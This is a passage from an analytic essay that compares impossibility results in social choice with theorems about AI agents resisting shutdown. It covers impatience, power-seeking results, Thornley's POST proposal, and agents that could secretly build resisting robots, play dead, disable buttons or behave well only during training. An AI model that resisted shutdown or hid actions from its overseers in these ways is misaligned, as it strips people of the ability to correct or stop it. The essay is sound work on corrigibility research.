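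Black showed that majority voting cannot cycle when an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences over the same line. The median ideal, here Bruno's 5 hours, beats every alternative because Ada and Bruno both prefer it to anything longer, and Bruno and Chloe both prefer it to anything shorter. The three voters in the majority cycle could not all have had such preferences, because each of their options was somebody's last choice. When three options lie on a line and everyone has a single peak, nobody ranks the middle one last. For groups like the housemates, majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

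The median also removes the reason to lie. Suppose each housemate writes down a number of hours and they run the heating for the median. Chloe wants 9 hours, but if she writes 20, the median is still 5. She can change it only by writing a number below 5, which gives her less heating. Ada can only push the result up, further from her ideal, and Bruno already has what he wants. The same reasoning works whatever the others write, so the rule is strategy-proof.

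The average does not have this property. Honest answers would give an average of 5 hours and 20 minutes, but Chloe can raise it to 9, her ideal, by writing 20. Ada's best reply is then to write 0, and soon nobody has a reason to answer honestly.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out all the strategy-proof rules that use only people's ideal points and treat everyone alike. Each rule adds fixed numbers to the ones people write down and takes the median. For example, if the housemates add two zeros to their 2, 5 and 9, the median is 2. This rule always heats the house for the shortest time that any of the three wants. With single-peaked preferences, a group can therefore choose from many strategy-proof rules, not only the dictatorships that Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem allows.

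However, no rule can make people's preferences single-peaked. Chloe might think that 5 hours of heating costs a lot without making the house warm, and so like 9 hours best, then 2, then 5. If Ada ranks the options 2, 5, 9 and Bruno ranks them 5, 9, 2, the majority cycle returns, even though only Chloe's preferences have two peaks.

The escape also needs the options to lie on a line. Suppose the three housemates have to agree on a temperature as well as a number of hours, and each prefers proposals closer to their own ideal combination. Their ideals are now points on a plane, and they form a triangle unless they line up. If a proposal is not on the side joining two people's ideals, some other point is closer to both ideals, and those two people form a majority for it. No point lies on all three sides of the triangle, so every proposal loses to another one.

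Adding voters seldom produces a proposal that can survive every challenge. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that with two or more dimensions, such a proposal usually exists only if the voters' ideals balance in pairs on opposite sides of it, which is very unlikely by chance. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that without such a proposal, a chair who chooses the order of votes can lead voters like these from any starting point to any other, including outcomes that all of them dislike.

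### Limiting an agent's goals

The shutdown theorems also cover a wide range of cases. They apply to any agent that meets their conditions, whatever its goal, and the First Theorem applies wherever the agent can influence its shutdown button. Developers could try to narrow this range by restricting the agent's goals or the situations it faces.

One restriction on goals is impatience, which limits what an agent will pay to influence its button. Suppose an agent finds 50 facts at every step and multiplies the value of a result by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. If shutdown at the next step would end its work for good, then avoiding shutdown is worth

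$$50\gamma + 50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{50\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

facts now. That comes to 4,950 facts if γ is 0.99, 450 if it is 0.9, and about 48 if it is 0.49.

Impatience therefore reduces how much an agent will give up to interfere with its shutdown button, but not to zero. Even with γ at 0.49, the agent would still give up 40 facts to do so. It would also do its job poorly. For example, it would never spend one step building a tool that permanently doubled its output, because the tool is worth building only if γ is above 0.5.

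Only an agent with γ at zero, which cares only about the next step, would give up nothing. Thornley points out that an agent takes a new step each time it acts, so the next step may be a fraction of a second away. He expects that such an agent would appear to us to be "flailing wildly".

Developers could instead let the agent be patient but give it only short tasks. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow 2025) describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or improve itself, because doing so would delay the milk. Once the milk arrives, shutdown no longer interferes with its goal. Until then, the agent still has a reason to avoid shutdown, as in Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

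This approach requires someone to divide every long project into short tasks, keep track of the plan, and pass on what each agent has learned. If a person does this, the work can go only as fast as that person can manage it. If another AI system does it, that system has a long-term goal, so developers have to worry about whether it will interfere with its own shutdown.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

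Restricting an agent's situations means ensuring that nothing it does changes the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. Prevent, Leave and Cause then lead to the same mix of outcomes, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another. The theorem's proof therefore fails, even for an agent that would much rather stay on. The game-playing program MuZero is an example, since none of its actions changes that chance.

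The restriction has to hold both in fact and in the agent's beliefs. An agent that wrongly thinks it can protect itself will still try, and may do damage in the attempt. It also isn't enough for the agent to be unaware of a way to protect itself, since it will stop being safe once it finds out.

For most purposes, this restriction sacrifices much of an agent's usefulness, because the agent might affect its shutdown button through the same channels that make it useful. Even an agent that only answers questions could try to talk its overseers out of pressing the button. Limiting an agent's access can still serve as one safeguard among several, but an agent that could not influence its overseers at all would have little to offer them outside settings such as board games.

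### How many goals favour staying on

Several theorems suggest that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, which would make it harder to restrict the agent to goals that don't.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. Suppose an agent values these endings at 10, 5 and 0, in some order. The ghost comes first in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does best by staying alive, because survival leads to two of the endings and death to only one, not because the agent values life.

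Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) had proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. For any reward function, they consider every way of reassigning its numbers to different states. If the agent's goal is to maximize its long-run average reward, and it could settle in any of several other states instead of shutting down, then avoiding shutdown is optimal under most of these reassignments.

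The result depends on the agent caring about the future. If γ is zero, only the next state matters, and a state that leads to many others has no advantage over one that leads to none. Turner and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with more options than the other. If every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, an agent with γ of zero is equally likely to do best in either room.

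Turner and colleagues considered only agents that choose perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli showed that it is enough for the agent to be retargetable, which roughly means that whenever its settings lead it to choose death, rearranging them would lead it to choose something else. For example, an agent might have a dial with six positions and choose the ghost, which kills it, only when the dial is at 1. This agent does not choose perfectly, but it survives in the other five positions. The theorem does not apply to an agent that chooses the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent is not retargetable.

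An agent that always shut down would escape the theorem in the same way, and would be just as useless. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because people want to be able to direct an AI system to many tasks.

### Goals that fit the training

Developers train an agent towards the goals they want rather than choosing its goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only training-compatible goals, meaning reward functions for which everything the trained agent does in its training situations is optimal.

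Many goals can pass this test. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the far end. Its behaviour fitted the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent reaches a new situation, in which it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there came up in training, so training does not constrain their rewards. The proof swaps the rewards of two of these states.

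For example, suppose γ is 0.9. If the agent shuts down, it gets the shutdown reward once. If it instead moves to another state and stays there forever, it collects that state's reward at every step, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the reward. If shutdown has a reward of 12 and the other state a reward of 1, shutting down is better, by 12 to 10. Swapping the two rewards makes carrying on better, by 120 to 1. Both reward functions fit the agent's training equally well, because the agent never visited either state.

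The other state only has to be recurrent, meaning that the agent can keep returning to it, even if it can't stay there. The agent must also be patient enough for the repeated visits to be worth more than one immediate visit. If there are *n* such states, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore favour carrying on, which is half for one such state and 90 per cent for nine.

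Impatience can reduce *n*. If the agent needs one extra step to reach a state where it can stay, its visits are worth γ/(1 − γ) times the reward, so the swap is sure to work only when γ is above 0.5. If it can reach that state immediately, the visits are worth 1/(1 − γ) times the reward, and the swap works for any γ above zero.

Krakovna and Kramar turn this count into a prediction by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. They call this a simplifying assumption and ask others to investigate how likely it is to hold. They ask the same about their assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all, that no reward is negative, and that the new situation leads only to unfamiliar states.

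### What the counts can predict

Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal chances is wrong. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake. You could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children, or walk away. You have probably never been in this situation, but you would almost certainly walk away, even with more bad options available, because you have learned what theft and cruelty are and recognise them in new settings. Thorstad argues that today's leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. Likewise, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour them in unfamiliar circumstances.

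In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad shows that the counts also depend on how one describes shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is a good prediction, and developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see all of Dreamland as much the same as shutdown, and counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

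Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random, and finds that much less follows than people have thought. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives a random value to every complete way the world could go, including which choice she makes. If Sia has only one choice to make, between two actions such as shutting down and carrying on, she is equally likely to prefer either. If there are three actions, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being her best option.

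Gallow does find that random desires make some choices more likely than others. Sia will tend to preserve her own desires, leave less to chance, and give herself more choices later. She tends to avoid chance because the value of an action with many possible results is an average of their values, which is usually close to the middle and so less often the best on offer, whereas an action with one certain result has the value of that result, which may be very high or very low.

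None of these tendencies is a drive to survive. Gallow points out that if Sia is new and disruptive, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. The tendency towards more choices overlaps with Turner and colleagues' result, since an agent that has shut down usually has no choices left. But survival and having more choices do not always go together, and Dreamland is one case where they don't.

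Turner himself has reservations about applying such results to trained systems. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he has argued that trained agents do not generally aim at the reward they received in training. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether today's leading models represent shutdown as a loss at all.

Thorstad's objections seem to me decisive against reading *n*/(*n* + 1) as the probability that a real agent will resist shutdown.

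The number of unvisited states in a model is weak evidence of what training teaches. Gallow's even odds are not very reassuring either, since an agent with a 50% chance of resisting shutdown is far from shutdownable.

### Checking a trained agent

Even if the counts are poor predictions, Krakovna and Kramar's swap poses a problem for anyone who wants to restrict an agent's goals, because it produces two goals that fit the training equally well but differ on shutdown. Thorstad may be right that training makes one much more likely than the other, but developers still can't tell from the agent's behaviour in training which one it has learned.

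Impatience has the same problem. If every training task ends within ten minutes, an agent that cares about nothing after that may behave exactly like one that would care if it had the chance, just as the two possible goals in CoinRun led to the same behaviour until someone moved the coin. Developers could add tasks in which waiting leads to a better outcome and check that the agent doesn't wait, but they can't test it with everything it might think worth waiting for once it is in use.

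An agent might also behave well because it expects a penalty for behaving badly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a model with unwanted goals could behave well for this reason throughout training, earn high rewards that would reinforce those goals, and then act on them more openly once it noticed training was over. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a model if it could recognise them as tests.

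Developers can sometimes guarantee how an agent will behave without knowing exactly what it wants. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a similar one. For language models, they prove a limit on how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs move away from those used in testing.

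Gunter and colleagues also consider agents that come close to maximising a known reward function. Suppose every agent within some margin of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, every agent within half that margin will then shut down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps, provided it doesn't "play dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. They show that an arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state, and the guarantee then fails.

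These guarantees cover only settings close to the tested ones, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns entirely new settings. The guarantee for near-perfect agents also requires developers to know which reward function the agent is maximising, which they can't confirm. So for now, nobody can verify after training that an agent's goals stay within a chosen range, at least not with the confidence needed to avoid the shutdown theorems' conclusions.

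A restriction on situations is easier to check, because engineers can review an agent's permissions, cut its network connection and test its shutdown button without knowing anything about its goals. The people around the agent are harder to account for, because no one can list everything it might say to persuade them not to press the button.

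## Giving up complete preferences

Instead of restricting voters' preferences, as Black did, other economists asked less of the collective ranking.

### Vetoes in place of a dictator

Gibbard showed in 1969 that if only a group's strict preferences have to be transitive, the group can avoid Arrow's dictator but ends up with an oligarchy. To see why, we can call a set of people decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does. The Pareto condition makes the whole group decisive. If two smaller sets, G and H, are also decisive, they must share members, since otherwise they could force opposite results.

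If everyone in G prefers A to B and everyone in H prefers B to C, the group prefers A to B and B to C, so it prefers A to C. But only people in both sets have to prefer A to C themselves. Someone in G alone can rank the options C, A, B, someone in H alone can rank them B, C, A, and everyone else can put C first. By independence, the group's ranking of A and C depends only on how people rank those two options, so the members common to G and H must be enough to make the group prefer A to C. A further step extends their power to every other pair. The overlap of any two decisive sets is therefore decisive too, and the overlap of all of them is the oligarchy.

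Arrow's stronger requirement, full transitivity, shrinks the oligarchy to one person. Suppose there are two oligarchs, one with the ranking A, B, C and the other with C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so the group does too. They disagree about the other pairs, so the group is indifferent between B and C, and between A and C. This violates full transitivity, under which a group that prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C must prefer A to C. The group's "indifference" also fails the test from Ines's pay rise, because replacing B with A, which is better, does not break the tie with C, so in effect the group has a preferential gap.

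Acyclicity is a still weaker demand, which only forbids strict preferences from forming a cycle. The group may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Acyclicity is enough to guarantee that some option is unbeaten. In 1972 the economists Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that individual vetoes return if the rule must also be positively responsive, meaning that a tie breaks in an option's favour as soon as one person moves towards it.

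Julian Blau and Rajat Deb reached a related result in 1977 for rules that treat all options alike and never count extra support against an option. Holliday and Kelley (2021) explain in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* that under these rules, if voters are divided into no more blocs than there are options, at least one bloc can veto any collective preference. If there are at least as many options as voters, each bloc can be a single person, so at least one person has a veto.

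Supermajority rules can avoid cycles by leaving some pairs of options unranked. Suppose 100 voters face three options, and the group prefers one option to another only if at least 67 people do. A cycle would need 67 votes for each of its three steps, or 201 votes, but each voter can agree with at most two steps, so there can be at most 200. A threshold of 66 would allow a cycle. The threshold needed rises with the number of options. With ten options it is 91 votes, so any ten people can block a decision.

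In 1984 the economist John Weymark let the group leave some pairs of options unranked but kept its ranking transitive, and he too found an oligarchy. The simplest rule of this kind ranks A at least as high as B only if everyone does, so it leaves the pair unranked when people disagree about which is better. Holliday and Kelley think this may suit a small committee that values unanimity, but not a large electorate.

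Gaps don't always help even this much. Holliday and Kelley show that there is still a dictator if the group's strict preferences are negatively transitive, which means that if A does not beat B and B does not beat C, then A does not beat C. Their proof treats every gap as a tie, which gives a complete and transitive ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies. Gaps therefore make a difference only if treating them as ties would make the ranking intransitive.

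### Relaxing two conditions together

Holliday and Kelley found a more successful escape by also weakening independence. They accept that A's advantage over B should depend only on how voters rank those two, but they think the other options can affect how large an advantage the group should require before ranking A above B.

For example, suppose voters 1 and 3 rank the options A, B, C and voter 2 ranks them B, A, C. It seems reasonable for the group to prefer A to B. In Condorcet's majority cycle, each voter has the same preference between A and B as in this example. But the three options are in symmetrical positions in the cycle, so a rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally, and avoids cycles, cannot rank any option above another. Independence requires the group's preference between A and B to be the same in both cases. Holliday and Kelley instead say that A has the same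 advantage over B in both cases but has to meet a higher standard in the second.

This lets a change of opinion about C remove the group's preference for A over B, but never reverse it. Nicholas Baigent proved in 1987 that if independence is weakened in this way but the ranking must still be complete and transitive, somebody has a veto. (The proof needs four options, not three as he first thought.) Weakening only the requirement on the ranking leads to the vetoes that Blau and Deb found. Holliday and Kelley weaken both, which leaves several rules with no dictator and nobody with a veto.

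One of these rules, Split Cycle, discards the narrowest victory in each majority cycle. If A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1, it discards C's victory over A, which leaves A as the only unbeaten option. Another rule ranks A above B if A covers B, meaning that a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B. The resulting ranking is transitive but can leave some pairs unranked, and it meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness and full independence.

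Arrow defended completeness on the grounds that a society has to end up with some outcome. Holliday and Kelley reply that a group can choose any unbeaten option, even if it can't compare that option with all the others. They also prove that a transitive ranking avoids vetoes only if a change of opinion about C can turn the group's preference for A over B into an inability to compare them, not just into indifference.

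This escape is much better than an oligarchy, but it does not always produce a decision. In Condorcet's example, each option beats one other by a single vote, so Split Cycle discards all three victories and the group still needs a tie-break.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley proposed partial rankings for AI systems in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He started from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no ranking of possible populations can respect certain strong intuitions about which are better. He concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not maximise a single, certain objective. They could instead leave some outcomes unranked, or spread probability over several complete rankings.

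The conflict remains even if a designer spreads probability across complete rankings. Suppose three intuitions put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Every complete ranking violates at least one of them, so no matter how the designer divides the probability, at least one intuition fails with a probability of a third or more. Eckersley called results of this kind uncertainty theorems.

Eckersley's gaps reflect doubt about which outcomes are better. Thornley instead uses gaps to stop an agent from caring about when it is shut down. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but none between trajectories of different lengths.

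With complete preferences, the fact-discovering agent had to have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Under POST, it has no preference in any of them. It still prefers discovering 4 facts in a long trajectory to discovering 3 in a long trajectory, but it has no preference between either of these and discovering 3 facts in a short trajectory.

Transitivity permits this pattern because a preferential gap, unlike indifference, can remain when one option is made slightly better. The proofs of the Second and Third Theorems both rely on Completeness, so without it both fail.

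These preferences are not negatively transitive either. Four facts in a long trajectory are not preferred to three in a short one, and three in a short one are not preferred to three in a long one, but four in a long one are preferred to three in a long one. As in social choice, the gaps in the preferences help because they don't behave like ties.

### From trajectories to lotteries

Real agents rarely know when they will be shut down, so they choose between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley wants them to have preferences only between same-length lotteries, which are lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same set of lengths. The probabilities themselves can differ. He derives this from POST with three further conditions:

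- Negative Dominance: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.
- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never go round in a circle.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if the agent has any preference between lotteries whose possible lengths only partly overlap, it also has the most clear-cut preferences of this kind, where one lottery is better in nearly every state of the world and worse in none.

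If two lotteries have no lengths in common, POST rules out any preference between their possible trajectories, and Negative Dominance then rules out a preference between the lotteries. The case of partial overlap is harder. The proof uses six lotteries and three equally likely states of the world. Here each entry gives the number of facts the agent finds and the length of its trajectory:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
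|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, short | 3, short | 3, short |
| B | 2, short | 2, short | 5, long |
| C | 1, short | 4, long | 4, long |
| D | 3, long | 3, long | 3, long |
| E | 5, short | 2, long | 2, long |
| F | 4, short | 4, short | 1, long |

A is better than B in the first two states, and the agent has no preference between them in the third. If two states out of three count as "nearly every state", the agent should prefer A to B. By the same reasoning, it should prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent cannot have preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. With more states, Thornley can construct similar cycles for stricter readings of "nearly every". The table works much like Condorcet's, with states in place of voters.

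Thornley argues that an agent with so many gaps need not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because these are almost never lotteries of different lengths. An agent that updates its beliefs on evidence in the standard way can never raise a probability from zero. If it gave some length no chance, it would bet everything against that length and go on doing so whatever it learned. A competent agent therefore gives every length at least a tiny probability, whichever action it takes. This makes resisting and allowing shutdown same-length lotteries, so the agent can prefer one to the other.

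### Why a neutral agent leaves its button alone

Thornley needs one more condition to show that the agent prefers allowing shutdown. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free cone and spins a wheel to choose the flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours. If the owner offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, you refuse, because you would be paying to make one flavour more likely when you don't prefer it to the others. Thornley calls the general principle, that an agent won't use up resources to shift probability between options it has no preference between, If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. He expects training to instil it, since developers have no reason to reward an agent for wasting resources in this way.

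A POST agent has no preference between lotteries of different lengths, so it will never give up anything to shift probability between shutdown times, a property called Neutrality. Cullen and colleagues rely on this derivation when they train agents to satisfy POST.

Suppose the fact-discovering agent learns that its overseers want to shut it down. It can allow this, or it can make early shutdown less likely by using resources it would otherwise have used to discover one fact.

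| | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 fact (90% chance) | 3 facts (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 facts (10% chance) | 2 facts (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its expected number of facts would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each shutdown time. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more fact than resisting for each time.

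Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for tax evasion. Whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you don't pay your taxes, so you shouldn't pay them. The argument leaves out that paying helps keep you out of jail. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which someone refuses to pay 10 dollars to keep their windscreen from being smashed. He replies that the reasoning fails there because the owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save the money and lose it. A POST agent has no such preference for a longer trajectory. This answers the charge of faulty reasoning, but not Thorstad's complaint that such an agent may get less done.

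Neutrality doesn't settle which action to choose when one is better if shutdown comes early and another is better if it comes late. Suppose an agent can take 1 dollar now, or invest and get 3 dollars later if it is still running. To handle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, using Transitivity and a limited principle about indifference. Under Neutrality+, the agent works out an action's expected utility for each length of time it might run, then takes a weighted sum of the results, ignoring how the action affects the probability of each length. With equal weight on both lengths, investing scores 0 + 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1, so the agent invests. Developers can change the weights so that the agent plans as if early shutdown were unlikely.

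The argument that the agent will leave the shutdown button alone assumes that resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because the agent could have spent the same resources on its goal. One exception he considers is an agent that builds a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Developers can guard against such accidents by having several ways to turn the agent off.

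The other exception arises if the agent would take surviving after resistance as evidence that it is powerful and could therefore find 10 facts at the second step. Resisting then looks better than allowing shutdown if shutdown comes late, and Neutrality no longer determines the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting. In his example, such slight resistance raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown by only 0.0001. He also expects that surviving without resistance would be good news for the agent, because it would suggest that people will let it pursue its goals. These replies are plausible, but they depend on what the agent believes about itself and its overseers.

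### Trades that leave the agent worse off

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they allow a money pump. Suppose Ines has no preference between surveying and the viola job, with or without the extra 100 euros. She swaps the better-paid viola offer for the surveying one, and then swaps that for the original viola offer. She has lost 100 euros a year without ever choosing something she liked less than what she had.

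Unlike the stamp collector, Ines was free to refuse these trades. She can also avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the better-paid viola job, she keeps the surveying offer. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen formalizes a rule of this kind and argues that agents who follow it do not end up with options they like less than others they could have had.

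As a side effect, the policy can make a gap work like a preference. Ines has no preference between surveying and the original viola job, but after rejecting the better-paid version she always chooses surveying. If this happened often enough, an agent that began with gaps could end up acting as if its preferences were complete, and the shutdown theorems would apply to it again.

Petersen answers by considering the whole sequence of choices. At the start, Ines could end up with the better-paid viola job, the original one or surveying. The policy excludes only the original viola job, which was worse than the better-paid one. She can still end up with either of the others, so the gap between them remains. This argument is convincing when she knows which offers are coming, but less so for an agent that acts for years under uncertainty, since a wide enough variety of choices might still close many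 of its gaps.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes another difficulty in inferring preferences from choices. Someone with a gap might refuse to swap the viola job for surveying, and also refuse the reverse swap. If a small bonus doesn't change either refusal, no single ranking explains both. Wentworth suggests modelling such a person as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto any change. This is Weymark's unanimity rule inside a single agent. Two members are enough to produce POST if they agree about trajectories of the same length, but one ranks every long trajectory above every short one and the other does the reverse.

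In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such a committee has a reason to give up its vetoes. Suppose one possible trade would give the first member 5 and cost the second 1, and an equally likely trade would give the second 5 and cost the first 1. The member who would lose vetoes each trade. If both members agree in advance to accept whichever trade comes up, each gains 2 on average. A committee that makes enough agreements like this will act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and so as if it had complete preferences.

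POST agents have some protection against this. Closing a gap takes resources, and a new preference between different lengths usually doesn't improve the agent's results at any given length. In those cases, an agent that satisfies Neutrality won't close the gap. Thornley also points out that an agent satisfying Neutrality+ has complete preferences over same-length lotteries, and that these are the only lotteries a competent agent will face. The gaps affect how it chooses among them, but a trader can't exploit the gaps. The more serious money pump comes from another condition that neutral agents violate.

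### A second condition has to go

That condition is the Independence axiom, a standard assumption behind expected utility that is distinct from Arrow's independence condition. It requires that an agent prefer X to Y exactly when it prefers a mixture of X and a third lottery Z to the same mixture of Y and Z. An agent that obeys this axiom cannot both satisfy POST and reliably choose Allow over Resist.

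Suppose the fact-discovering agent satisfies POST, Transitivity and Independence, ranks lotteries of any one length by their expected number of facts, and prefers Allow to Resist. It must also prefer an improved version of Allow to a worsened version of Resist:

| | Short, 0 facts | Short, 2 facts | Long, 1 fact | Long, 3 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Allow | 10% | 80% | – | 10% |
| Worsened Resist | 10% | – | 80% | 10% |

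The two lotteries differ only in the middle columns, and Independence lets us cancel the parts they share. If the agent preferred Allow to Resist, it would therefore have to prefer 2 facts in a short trajectory to 1 in a long one, which POST forbids. A similar argument shows that the agent can't prefer Resist to Allow. It therefore has a gap between them, so it may resist.

Giving up Completeness alone is therefore not enough. Giving up Independence alone would not help either, since the proof of the Second Theorem never used it. Thornley's agents give up both, as Holliday and Kelley weakened two of Arrow's conditions together. The agents violate Independence because the principle about costly shifts gives them a preference for Allow that POST and Independence together would rule out.

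Thornley acknowledges the violation, which can make an agent's plans conflict with its later choices. In a version of his example, a coin toss will decide the agent's prospects. If the coin lands tails, the agent will certainly have a long trajectory with 1 fact. If it lands heads, the agent can allow shutdown or resist:

| After heads | Short trajectory | Long trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 fact (80% chance) | 6 facts (20% chance) |
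| Resist | 1 fact (20% chance) | 5 facts (80% chance) |

Once the coin has landed heads, a neutral agent allows shutdown, since this is better for a long trajectory and no worse for a short one. Before the toss, however, it prefers to plan to resist. Tails would bring a long trajectory with only 1 fact, so the agent can raise its average for long trajectories by making a good one more likely after heads. It averages 2.8 facts in a long trajectory if it plans to resist and 1.8 if it plans to allow shutdown. With equal weight on both lengths, it would give up almost half a fact to build a robot that resists on its behalf after heads. Once the coin landed heads, it would accept a further loss to switch the robot off.

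Soares and colleagues called this behaviour managing the news. Thornley argues that it should rarely matter in practice, because the agent must be able to bind itself in advance, which takes resources, and because it will choose the cheapest method even if its overseers are almost certain to notice and shut it down. In one of his examples, a neutral agent can build its robot secretly for a dollar or openly for half a dollar, and it builds openly despite a 99 per cent chance of immediate shutdown.

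This reply assumes that secrecy's only benefit is avoiding shutdown. But people who know about the robot may dismantle it even if they leave the agent running. A secret robot could then be better for the agent at every shutdown time after the robot is built, and Neutrality would not rule out building it secretly. The same applies to an agent that wants to change its own preferences so that it will resist shutdown later. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and resource-intensive, and suggests that overseers can make them more so.

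Giving up complete preferences therefore leads to another impossibility, as Sen's escape led to oligarchy. This one is milder, because hardly anyone needs an AI agent to satisfy Independence for its own sake, whereas the vetoes in an oligarchy change who holds power. But developers lose the assurance that an agent that would never resist shutdown today won't arrange to resist it tomorrow.

Another conflict remains whatever gaps the agent's preferences have. Thornley describes an agent that earns money for its user. It can earn 1 dollar honestly, with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or steal 2 dollars, with a 99 per cent chance of early shutdown. If it isn't shut down early, it will earn another 100 dollars. A neutral agent steals, because stealing leaves it with an extra dollar whether it is shut down early or late.

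Suppose the agent is about to be shut down. It can earn 2 dollars and leave the button alone, or earn 1 dollar and use the rest of its effort to disable the button. The payoffs and probabilities are the same as before, so an agent that cares only about money and judges actions by these lotteries must either work honestly and disable the button, or steal and leave it alone. To get honest work and an untouched button, developers have to make the agent care about theft itself. Thornley proposes to do this by retraining the agent whenever it behaves recklessly. A neutral agent should allow this retraining, but the developers may discover what to train against only after the money is gone.

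## Choosing at random

Gibbard's 1973 theorem covered only deterministic voting rules. He removed that restriction in 1977, and economists have since studied many ways of using lotteries to get around impossibility theorems. Researchers also use random choice to train AI agents to satisfy POST, though for a different purpose.

### Voting by lottery

Suppose each voter writes their favourite option on a ballot, an official draws one ballot at random, and the option on it wins. This rule, called random dictatorship, gives nobody a reason to lie. If the official draws your ballot, you get whatever you wrote, so you do best by writing your favourite. If the official draws someone else's, yours makes no difference. The rule also gives everyone an equal chance to decide, and it never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one.

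Gibbard proved that with three or more options, the only rules that are both strategy-proof and efficient pick a voter at random and adopt that voter's favorite option. Efficient here means never choosing an option that everyone likes less than another. The designer can decide only how likely each voter is to be picked. A few more rules are strategy-proof if efficiency is not required. For example, an official could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Voters still do best by voting honestly, but everyone may prefer a third option to both of the two drawn.

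Random dictatorship never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite, even if everyone would prefer it to the draw. Suppose Mara values a holiday in the mountains at 10, by a lake at 9 and by the sea at 0, while her sister Lena values the sea at 10, the lake at 9 and the mountains at 0. If they draw a ballot, they go to the mountains or the sea, and the holiday is worth 5 to each of them on average. The lake would give each of them 9, but it cannot win. By Gibbard's theorem, any efficient rule that chose the lake here would give somebody a reason to lie in some other case.

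The economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin found a similar trade-off in 2001 for sharing out objects. Suppose four lodgers move into a house with four rooms. Amir and Bea like the garden room best, then the balcony room, the attic and the cellar. Cleo and Dan like the balcony room best, then the garden room, the cellar and the attic. They draw lots for the order, and each takes their favourite of the rooms left. This is strategy-proof, because a lodger's report can't affect which rooms are left when their turn comes.

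However, it wastes some of their chances. If Amir and Bea draw the first two turns, one of them takes the balcony room, which Cleo and Dan both like best. The reverse is equally likely. All four would be better off if they could trade these chances before the draw:

| Each lodger's chance of getting their | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice | 4th choice |
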